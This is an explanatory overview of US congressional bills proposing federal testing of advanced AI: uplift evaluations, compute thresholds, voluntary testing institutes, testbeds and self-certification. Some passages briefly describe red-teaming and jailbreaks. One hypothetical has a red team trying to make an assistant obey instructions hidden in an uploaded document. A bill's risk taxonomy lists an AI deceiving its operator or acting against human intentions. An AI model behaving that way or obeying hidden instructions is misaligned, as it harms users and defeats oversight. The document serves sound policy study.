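# US congressional bills proposing mandatory federal evaluation of advanced AI

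## What a federal testing mandate is and how a bill becomes law

A federal testing mandate is a requirement, set by Congress, that advanced AI systems be evaluated for dangerous capabilities or behavior. The law can assign the testing to the developer, a private auditor the developer hires, or a government agency. Since 2023, members of both parties have proposed mandates of each kind, as well as bills for voluntary testing and bills that would halt some AI development. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of them, and no federal statute requires developers of general-purpose AI models to test them before release.

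The proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The sponsors of these bills worry mainly that such a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. Some also worry that the people running a model could lose control of it.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation for dangerous capabilities compares what a person can do with a model against what the same person can do without it. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Sen. Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, uses this comparison. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would first set a "baseline risk", meaning how far a person could get toward a cyberattack, or toward a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, without help from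 a covered frontier model. The evaluation would then measure whether the model's outputs raise the risk above that baseline.

The bill leaves the design of the test to the Commerce Department. In one hypothetical version, testers recruit forty people with some college biology and ask them all the same questions about the hard steps in producing a dangerous pathogen. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. Specialists grade the answers without knowing who had the model. If four people in the internet-only group and eleven in the other group reach a workable answer, the success rate is 20 percent without the model and 55 percent with it, a difference evaluators call uplift.

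Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Testers check whether those refusals can be bypassed through red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make the model cause harm. They use jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the government's red teams to have expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors".

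Thirty-five points of uplift on a written exercise may or may not mean that anyone could make the pathogen. Under Romney's bill, that judgment would depend on standardized scoring rubrics that the Commerce Department had yet to write. A test that finds no danger is weaker evidence than one that finds some, because a more skilled red team might have succeeded. Romney's definition of the baseline excludes only *covered* frontier models, so people in the comparison group could use any smaller model. As smaller models improve, the baseline rises and the same frontier model appears to add less.

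A testing law first has to define which models it covers, and most of the bills start from training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's internal numbers, its weights, over very large amounts of data. Both the Romney and the Hawley–Blumenthal bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Romney's bill would also require companies to report any data center with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training takes longer because hardware does not sustain its theoretical maximum.

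A company can estimate the number of operations a training run will use before it starts. But this number only approximates capability, because a developer who finds a more efficient method gets a stronger model from the same number of operations. Drafters also have to decide which operations count. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification by the developer.

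### What federal law provides in December 2026

The closest thing to a federal testing regime is voluntary. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the defense of classified networks, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

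The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model in development qualifies for the designation and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to those partners, which may happen before the public release. The designation depends on cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

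Under a limiting clause in the order, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause binds the agencies that carry out the order but leaves Congress free to legislate. Presidents have little room to go further alone, because an executive order directs the government and generally cannot put new duties on private companies without authority from a statute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests frontier models by agreement with developers.

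At an event on November 17, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the choice between voluntary and mandatory safeguards a central disagreement in AI policy, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology. He argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. In the order's statement of purpose, the administration attributes the American industry's growth to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation".

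### The path of a bill

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. The bill receives a number, with the prefix H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate, and goes to one or more committees with authority over its subject. The House sent the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, according to the legislative tracking site LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026).

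The committee's chair largely decides whether the bill goes further. If it does, the committee holds a markup, a session in which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get a markup. Bills that clear committee may still wait for a floor vote, because the majority party's leaders control the House schedule. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

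A simple majority passes a bill in the House. In the Senate, debate on most bills can continue until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so in practice a contested bill needs 60 votes. This fall, a bill on the electricity costs of data centers fell three votes short. The House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16, and Senate Democrats then blocked it on a 57-to-43 vote, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

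Both chambers have to pass the same text, which the president then signs or vetoes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That would be enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but it is four short of 60 in the Senate and well short of an override in either chamber.

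Sponsors sometimes avoid a separate vote by attaching their text to a bill that Congress almost has to pass. Lau and colleagues write that in November 2026 lawmakers were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defense authorization bill.

A Congress lasts two years, and when it ends, every bill that has not become law expires. Supporters have to introduce it again under a new number. Romney introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended on January 3. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, now lists it as "defunct". Bills pending today will expire on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants his bill on shutting down dangerous systems passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new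 Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports his view that it "can be done".

### Bills, discussion drafts, outlines and frameworks

Only a bill that has been introduced can become law. A discussion draft looks like a bill, with numbered sections and definitions, but its sponsors publish it to collect comments. Press coverage often confuses the two. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. "This discussion draft isn't a final product", they wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Seven weeks later they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan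 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), dates the FRONTIER Act to June, when the draft was released, but the bill was introduced on July 23.

Lawmakers can publish an outline or section-by-section summary of a bill before, or without, its legal text. In November 2026, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, and Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision would change the bill's preemption, or displacement, of state AI laws so that stricter state laws survive. Its text had not been published by November 26, so H.R. 9925 as introduced remained the version before the House.

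A framework is looser still, since it only states what legislation should achieve. Romney's bill began as a framework that he and three other senators set out in a letter to the Senate's AI working group (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The later bill drew on it, according to the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Sen. Mark Warner's Framework for America's AI Future, published in July 2026, also contains a proposal named the SAFE AI Act. A framework can commit its sponsors to testing without settling who is covered or what happens to a company that refuses, the two points on which mandates differ most.

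### What to ask of each bill

The bills differ on who does the testing, which matters because the tester has to be both competent and independent. Romney's bill would have the developer run an evaluation that the government designed and then review the results. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department do the testing. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations, which are private auditors with a federal license. Their work would be closer to an audit of the company than to a test of one model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes it as an ongoing assessment of whether a developer's risk framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

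A bill's coverage criteria determine how many companies have to take part. Some bills use training compute alone. Lieu's bill instead sets thresholds of more than $100 million in computing costs for training and at least $500 million in operator revenue from the system in the previous year.

The more a developer hands over, the deeper a test can go and the more damage a leak could do. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy secretary demand a model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on November 10 with Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require developers to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

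A bill can require testing without requiring a model to pass before release. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that takes part and supplies what the secretary requests could release its model whatever the tests find, while one that refuses would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Romney's bill would let the government prohibit release because of the result, and knowingly defying the prohibition would carry up to ten years in prison. Gottheimer's bill would generally make release depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its own deadline. The FRONTIER Act would not tie release to a test or its result, though the Commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

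The table lists the main proposals by date. Two entries have no bill text before Congress and one has been overtaken by a bill: DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the private-auditor scheme in the June draft, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a text that Senate negotiators were drafting in September.

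| Proposal | Number | Sponsors | Date | Testing mechanism | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | S. 3312 | Thune, Klobuchar | Nov 2023 | Companies certify their own highest-impact systems | Expired Jan 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | S. 4178 | Cantwell, Young, others | Apr 2024 | Voluntary, through a federal institute | Expired Jan 2025 |
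| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | H.R. 9497 | Obernolte, others | Sept 2024 | Voluntary, through a federal center | Expired Jan 2025 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | S. 5616 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Dec 19, 2024 | Developer runs federal evaluation; Commerce can block release | Expired Jan 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Sept 29, 2025 | Energy Department tests; release requires taking part | Senate Commerce Committee |
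| Great American AI Act | None | Obernolte, Trahan | June 2026 | Licensed private auditors | Discussion draft; source of H.R. 9925 |
| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | None | Warner | July 2026 | Testing and verification led by the federal standards institute, NIST | Part of a framework |
| FRONTIER Act | H.R. 9925 | Obernolte, Trahan, others | July 23, 2026 | Licensed private auditors; emergency orders | Two House committees; Trahan revising |
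| AI Kill Switch Act | H.R. 9917 | Lieu, Moran | July 23, 2026 | No test; Homeland Security can order a shutdown | House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | House and Senate bills | Sanders, Casar | Sept 2026 | No test; release ban, and a pause until a federal agency exists | Introduced in both chambers |
| Senate negotiators' text | None | Senate negotiators | Sept 2026 | Government could block unsafe models | Draft, reported by Stan |
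| American AI Security Act | House bill | Gottheimer, Lawler | Nov 10, 2026 | NSA review within 30 days, extendable by 30 | Two House committees |

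## Bills for a voluntary federal testing institute and government testbeds

The least compulsory proposals would fund government testing of AI models without requiring companies to submit them. Most would write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, into law or build laboratories where the government could run tests.

### An office without a statute

The Commerce Department announced the office in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so the institute had to ask them for access. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's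 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results that November and December.

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 but did not close the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its current name and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its agreements with developers remained voluntary.

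Because no statute had created the office, Lutnick could change its name and priorities by announcement, and a later secretary could close it the same way. Its funding is also uncertain. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The institute bills of 2024

Sens. Maria Cantwell (D-WA) and Todd Young (R-IN) led the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178). The version the Senate Commerce Committee approved would have added the institute to the statute that governs NIST. The institute's mission would have been to "assist the private sector and agencies in developing voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. It could have assessed systems using only public information or information that companies volunteered, and its director would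 have gained no new enforcement power.

Companies that cooperated could have marked material as confidential, which would have exempted it from public-records requests and kept it from everyone in government outside the institute. Other agencies could have received only aggregated data without identifying details. This would have reassured developers worried about leaks, but it might also have stopped the institute from showing the NSA the evidence behind an alarming result.

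The committee narrowed the institute's own testing role. The introduced bill would have had the institute perform regular capability evaluations. In the committee's version, the institute would assess systems and support red-teaming, while NIST and the Energy Department ran a separate seven-year testbed program. That program would have given priority to security weaknesses, including a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own and its usefulness to someone building a weapon. Vendors of foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, would have had "the opportunity to voluntarily test" the models there, as would companies that build AI agents or robots on them.

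The House counterpart, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), came from Obernolte and Lieu, who led the House's AI task force. The bill would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability to research the robustness, resilience and safety of AI, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) places the center under the Commerce official who heads NIST. A summary by the advocacy site Modern Action, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, adds that the standards would have been voluntary, that companies would not have had to share private data, and that the center would have closed after six years unless Congress extended it.

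OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all endorsed H.R. 9497, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). So did the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two groups that lobby for AI safeguards. Companies had little reason to object to the bill because the center it proposed could not require anything of them.

### How a testbed would work

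The *TEST AI Act of 2023* (S. 3162), from Sen. Ben Ray Luján (D-NM) and colleagues from both parties, would build AI testbeds, which the bill defines as facilities or mechanisms equipped for rigorous and repeatable testing. An AI testbed might be an isolated network at a national laboratory that holds a copy of the AI system and simulations of whatever the system will connect to.

Under the version the Senate Commerce Committee approved, the Commerce and Energy secretaries would first sign a memorandum giving NIST access to the Energy Department's staff, computers and laboratories. NIST would supply its experience in managing AI risk, and the Energy Department would supply technical expertise, data and computing power. Sen. Luján's office claims in *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* that no other agency has enough of these resources. Luján worked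 on the bill with the Sandia and Los Alamos laboratories, both in his state, according to his office's *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*.

Within a year of enactment, the two agencies would start a pilot program and set up at least one testbed. They could make the testbed a classified facility if necessary, which would let testers work with secret information about weapons. The program's "primary focus" would be AI systems that federal agencies already use or are considering. Companies and universities could help carry out the program, but the bill neither requires developers to submit models nor sets out a procedure for doing so.

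If the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted an AI assistant for its hospitals, a red team at the testbed might try to make the assistant reveal patient records or obey instructions hidden in an uploaded document. A blue team would examine the system's security from the defender's side and suggest fixes. The department could use the findings when deciding whether to buy the assistant, but the bill does not create a certificate or a passing score.

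The program's lasting product would be standards for finding and fixing weaknesses in AI systems. NIST and the Energy Department would have a year from the program's start to develop metrics for judging whether the program works. They would report to Congress within three years of the start and annually after that, until the program ended seven years after enactment.

The bill as introduced called for annual assessments of how people might misuse AI, and its testbeds would have supported federal oversight of AI, including commercial uses. The committee replaced those provisions with help for federal agencies' own "adoption and use" of AI. A testbed with that focus would test frontier models mostly when agencies were considering using them.

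On May 7, 2025, Luján and four colleagues introduced *S. 1633* (2025), a new TEST AI Act that concentrates on measurement standards. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, a working group would have a year to publish a strategy on issues such as reliability, security and bias. The agencies would finish the testbeds within two years of enactment, and NIST would report to Congress within 180 days of the first demonstration. Sen. Durbin's office (2025) presented the bill as groundwork for national evaluation standards, starting with AI used by federal agencies.

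The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have authorized far more, $2.4 billion a year for five years, which is 240 times CAISI's maximum appropriation for fiscal 2026. Only part of the money would have gone to testing, and the rest would have paid for the department to build its own AI models, computing systems and training data. The bill would have given each of at least eight research centers at national laboratories $30 million or more a year.

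Part of the program would have evaluated and reduced AI risks, starting with a taxonomy of dangerous abilities relevant to the department's work. The bill's list included producing nuclear weapons information, deceiving a human operator, and acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions. The department would have sought voluntary partnerships with companies. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

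### What a statute would add in 2026

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would also establish CAISI in law. Rep. Trahan's office writes in *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* that CAISI would evaluate AI systems, monitor progress in the field and write voluntary guidelines. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 through 2029. CAISI could also collect fees from auditors and the largest developers, and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. A separate program, run by NIST and the Energy Department, would provide testbeds and develop automated evaluations.

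CAISI would also license the private auditors that the draft would require large developers to hire, but testing by CAISI itself would remain voluntary.

Obernolte also sponsored a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), that would write CAISI into law without the audit requirement. The main section of the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* is titled "Artificial Intelligence Advancement and Reliability", almost the name of his 2024 bill. H.R. 9363 would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032.

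At the committee's June markup, Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the office needs. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts it can hire. Because an authorization only permits Congress to spend the money, the office would still depend on the annual appropriations bills.

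A statute would make CAISI harder for a future secretary to close, because Congress would have to repeal the law first. It could also give the office clearer duties, more money and better hiring powers. None of the institute bills would let the office compel testing, demand a model from a developer or stop a release.

### How far the bills got

Four of these bills won a committee vote. S. 4178 and the TEST AI Act did so on July 31, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* and AIP's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, respectively. H.R. 9497 passed its committee by voice vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*.

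| Bill | Introduced | Committee approval | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act, S. 3162 | Oct 30, 2023 | Senate Commerce, July 31, 2024 | Reported to the Senate Dec 17, 2024; expired |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178 | Apr 18, 2024 | Senate Commerce, July 31, 2024 | Reported to the Senate Dec 18, 2024; expired |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497 | Sept 2024 | House Science, Sept 11, 2024, voice vote | Expired |
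| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | 2026 | House Science, June 25, 2026, 29–0 | Not on the House floor by mid-September |

Supporters made their main push in late 2024. In October, a coalition of more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits urged congressional leaders to authorize the institute by the end of the year. In mid-December, almost five months after the committee's vote, Cantwell reported the two Senate bills to the full chamber, which made them eligible for a floor vote. The Congress had about two weeks left, and passing a bill that quickly generally requires every senator's consent. Neither bill received a floor vote.

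The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), the successor to S. 4178, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on February 26, 2026. The unanimous House committee vote that June suggests putting CAISI into law faces little open opposition, although members have yet to agree on its budget.

### Warner's SAFE AI Act

Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced a testing program under the SAFE AI Act (*Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*) on July 21, 2026. The bill covers only models that generate realistic images or video, and aims to stop them from producing child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images of adults. It does not cover models' help with cyberattacks or weapons. Crowell & Moring described the bill as a NIST-led process to "test and verify AI models", without mentioning that it covers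 only one kind of harm.

The bill would not compel any developer to test. NIST would begin work on benchmarks within 90 days of enactment and open a "voluntary vendor test program" within 180 days. The bill would put pressure on developers through federal purchasing. Agencies could not buy or use a model if an agency head or the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, found that it failed NIST's guidance on these images, or if a federal court found that it had produced such material.

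The bill's text does not bar federal agencies from using a model because it is untested, although *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes the bill as banning federal use of any untested or unverified model. A developer could skip NIST's program and keep its federal customers unless an official or a court found against its model.

Some provisions would bind private parties. The bill would prohibit selling tools designed mainly to remove a model's safeguards against generating child sexual abuse material. It would also let people sue a developer for statutory damages of $50,000 if its weak safeguards allowed someone to use their likeness in such material. The threat of lawsuits might persuade developers to take the test, though passing it would not protect them from being sued.

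Warner proposed mandatory testing in a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061). According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the bill would require companies to give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release and would fine those that fail to comply at least $100,000 a day. Press reports such as Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describe Warner's package as requiring government tests of the most advanced models, which fits this bill and not the SAFE AI Act.

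### When a developer declines

CAISI's work with OpenAI shows what cooperation can achieve without a regulator ordering tests or repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the center had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have combined them to take control of the systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

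Voluntary programs also give companies reasons to take part. Government testers can use classified weapons information that a private company may not be allowed to hold, and confidentiality rules like those in S. 4178 lower the risk of sharing a model with them. NIST can also revise a voluntary test as models change, without the formal process for amending a regulation.

Testing under these bills depends on the company agreeing. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and leading developers backed government testing of new models before release, but did not make it binding. Politico reported in April 2024 that Britain's AI Safety Institute still could not test most of the leading companies' models before release, and the companies faced no penalty for this.

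CAISI can test some models without the developer's permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models' weights. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. But CAISI tested the models after their release, when people had already downloaded copies that no one could recall.

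An agency without legal authority to require access can only ask a company to share a model whose weights are private. The company can share one model and withhold the next, or offer access too late for a thorough test. Outsiders might not find out, because S. 4178 did not require anyone to publish the names of companies that refused.

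## Self-certification under the Thune–Klobuchar accountability bill

Under the voluntary bills, a company can decline to test. The *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), S. 3312, would have removed that choice for some uses of AI. Sens. John Thune (R-SD) and Amy Klobuchar (D-MN) introduced it with four colleagues in November 2023. It would have required companies running AI in the most sensitive settings to meet federal testing standards and certify to the Commerce Department that they did. Companies would have been responsible for their own testing, and no official or outside auditor would have had to confirm the result.

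Thune preferred self-certification to licensing, in which a company needs the government's permission to operate. His office argued that self-certification would create fewer bottlenecks with the federal government and leave more room for innovation, according to Axios' *Thune readies AI certification bill* (2023). Some large AI companies and some lawmakers favored licensing at the time.

The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the bill in 2024. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), sent to the full Senate that December, contains both the introduced text and the committee's version. The two differ on several points that matter for testing.

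### Two classes that depend on use

A company's duties under S. 3312 depended on what its system was for. The bill set no compute threshold, and the training method made no difference.

High-impact systems are those that make decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. The committee added government services to this list. Software that rejects job applicants could qualify. High-impact systems would not have needed a certificate, but the deployer, meaning the organization that uses or operates the system, would have had to send Commerce a report before putting it to use and every year afterward. The committee excused companies that already follow another federal agency's risk-management rules.

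Critical-impact systems are those used in criminal justice, to directly manage critical infrastructure, or to collect biometric data, such as face scans, without a person's consent. The committee limited infrastructure to a list that includes energy, transportation, communications and water. The introduced bill covered only systems used to make decisions, and the committee added software that helps a person make them. Both versions exclude systems that only the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies use.

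In both classes, the use also had to pose a "significant risk" to safety or threaten constitutional rights. The bill as introduced defined that risk as a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability and long-duration harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, objected in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) that the failure of a system running critical infrastructure may be unlikely but would be catastrophic. In the committee's version, a risk of severe harm counts as significant even if its probability is low.

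The institute also wanted to drop the risk condition, because a company could claim that it did not expect its system to be dangerous and so skip the assessment that would test whether it was. The committee kept the condition.

### From risk assessment to certificate

The bill would have required nongovernmental deployers of critical-impact AI systems to finish a risk assessment at least 30 days before putting a system into service and to update it at least every two years. The assessment would have described the system's capabilities, its expected costs and benefits, and how the organization measures and manages risk. The organization would have decided how much risk to tolerate.

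If another company had developed the system, that company would have had to give the deployer the information it needed, including a description of the training data and the system's known limitations. The deployer would have had 90 days after finishing the assessment to send Commerce a report on it. Neither version of the bill would have let the Commerce secretary keep a system from the public because of what the report contained.

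Companies could also withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. The Future of Life Institute argued that most of the useful information about an AI system could fall into those categories, and that the secretary would have no way to notice what was missing. The committee narrowed the exemption slightly, from information "relating to" a trade secret to information "constituting" one.

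The Commerce Department would have written the standards. It would have had 180 days to appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, consumer groups and elsewhere. Within a year of enactment, it would have had to write a three-year certification plan, and it could not have issued a standard until the committee and Congress had received the plan. After public comment, a new standard would normally have taken effect six months to a year after the department issued it.

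If the department used the full year for its plan, no company would have had to certify anything until about 18 months after enactment. The wait could have been much longer, because neither version set a deadline for the first standard.

Once a standard applied, the deployer would have had to certify that its system complied. It could not issue the certificate if it should have known, with reasonable care, that the certificate was false or misleading in an important respect. The certification clause did not require the deployer to hire a tester or submit test results. The secretary could grant temporary exemptions for new features that were at least as safe as the standard required.

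The Future of Life Institute described self-certification as companies "grading their own homework". It conceded that self-certification can start quickly, but that advantage is smaller when companies must first wait for standards. The institute argued that if Commerce could develop standards in three years, it could also set up independent checks in that time.

### Corrections, penalties and missing certificates

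A deployer that discovered its system did not meet a standard would have had to tell the secretary without undue delay and fix the problem. Within 10 days of that notice, it would have had to report what went wrong and what it had done about it. If the secretary found the problem first, the secretary would have ordered a correction and could have penalized the deployer if its response was inadequate. The committee added an express power for the secretary to investigate, including after a complaint from an outsider.

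The maximum fine for each violation was originally $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever was greater. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that many violations would involve no transaction, which would leave $300,000 as the limit. It calculated that this was 0.00014 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue. The committee replaced the value of the transaction with the value of the AI product, which could allow much larger fines. However, the bill does not explain how to value a product a company built for its own use.

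Neither version made certification a condition of deployment, so an uncertified system could have kept running until the secretary or a court stopped it. If a standard applied and a deployer did not certify, the secretary would have ordered the deployer to comply and could then have fined it. The attorney general could have asked a federal court for an injunction. The secretary could have barred the deployer from deploying the system only if the violation was intentional.

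The Future of Life Institute argued that the government would rarely be able to prove intent without internal documents. This is a serious problem when a company tests carelessly and certifies a noncompliant system. Intent would be easier to show if a company ignored an order to certify and kept its system running.

### A grid-control system, step by step

Suppose a software company designs a system that recommends how to reroute electricity when a transmission line fails. A privately owned utility plans to start using it on June 1, and a Commerce standard is already in force. The utility could argue that the introduced bill doesn't cover the system because it only advises operators, who make the decisions. The committee's version would cover it because it helps operators decide and because a bad recommendation could cut power to hospitals.

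The software company gives the utility its documentation, including a warning that the training data contained few ice storms. The utility finishes its risk assessment by May 2 and has until July 31 to report to Commerce. By then the system may have been running for 60 days. The bill as introduced might not have required an assessment before launch, because it based the deadline on the date a system became publicly available, and a utility may never offer its control software to the public. The committee added the date of deployment as another basis for the deadline.

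Under the hypothetical standard, the system must keep a simulated grid stable through 1,000 equipment failures, some of them with sensors sending false readings. The utility runs the simulations and the system fails 12, all during ice storms. The software company retrains the system with more winter data. The utility repeats all 1,000 simulations because retraining can introduce new errors. The system passes, and the utility certifies to the secretary that the system complies.

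In October, the utility's engineers find that a software update has made the system trust false sensor readings. They notify Commerce, reverse the update and send a report within 10 days. The bill would not automatically require them to switch off the system during the repair. A city-owned utility using the same software would have none of these duties because the bill covers only nongovernmental deployers.

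### Why a frontier model could fall outside the bill

S. 3312 would not have required a company to test a general-purpose chatbot it offered to the public, however capable the model was, because the company would not be using it to manage a power grid or decide criminal cases. If someone used the chatbot to plan an attack on the grid, that would not make it a system for managing infrastructure. The bill therefore would not have required the weapons and cyberattack evaluations in Romney's proposal.

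A frontier model could come under the bill indirectly. If a utility's system for rerouting electricity ran on one, the utility would have to assess and certify that system, and the model's developer would have to supply documentation. The bill would not require anyone to check the model's knowledge of how to make pathogens, because that has no bearing on rerouting electricity.

The introduced bill listed a "critical-impact foundation model" among the things an assessment should describe but did not define the term, and the committee deleted the term. Both versions directed NIST to work on ways to detect anomalous behavior in AI systems but did not require developers to use those methods.

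The Future of Life Institute wanted the critical-impact class to include general-purpose systems more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the bill was introduced. It argued that such systems have many uses and can develop abilities nobody trained them to have, so a developer's intentions don't reliably indicate how dangerous the systems are. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would now cover many small, inexpensive models.

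Regulating by use makes it easier to write standards in the "objective terms" the bill required, because engineers can write a test for a grid system's defined job, whereas a general-purpose model has no single job.

### The model of vehicle safety

Much of the certification scheme closely follows federal car safety law. Under a system Congress created in 1966, carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the government does not approve a car before it goes on sale. As in S. 3312, the standards must be practicable and objective, and a company may not issue a certificate that it should know is false.

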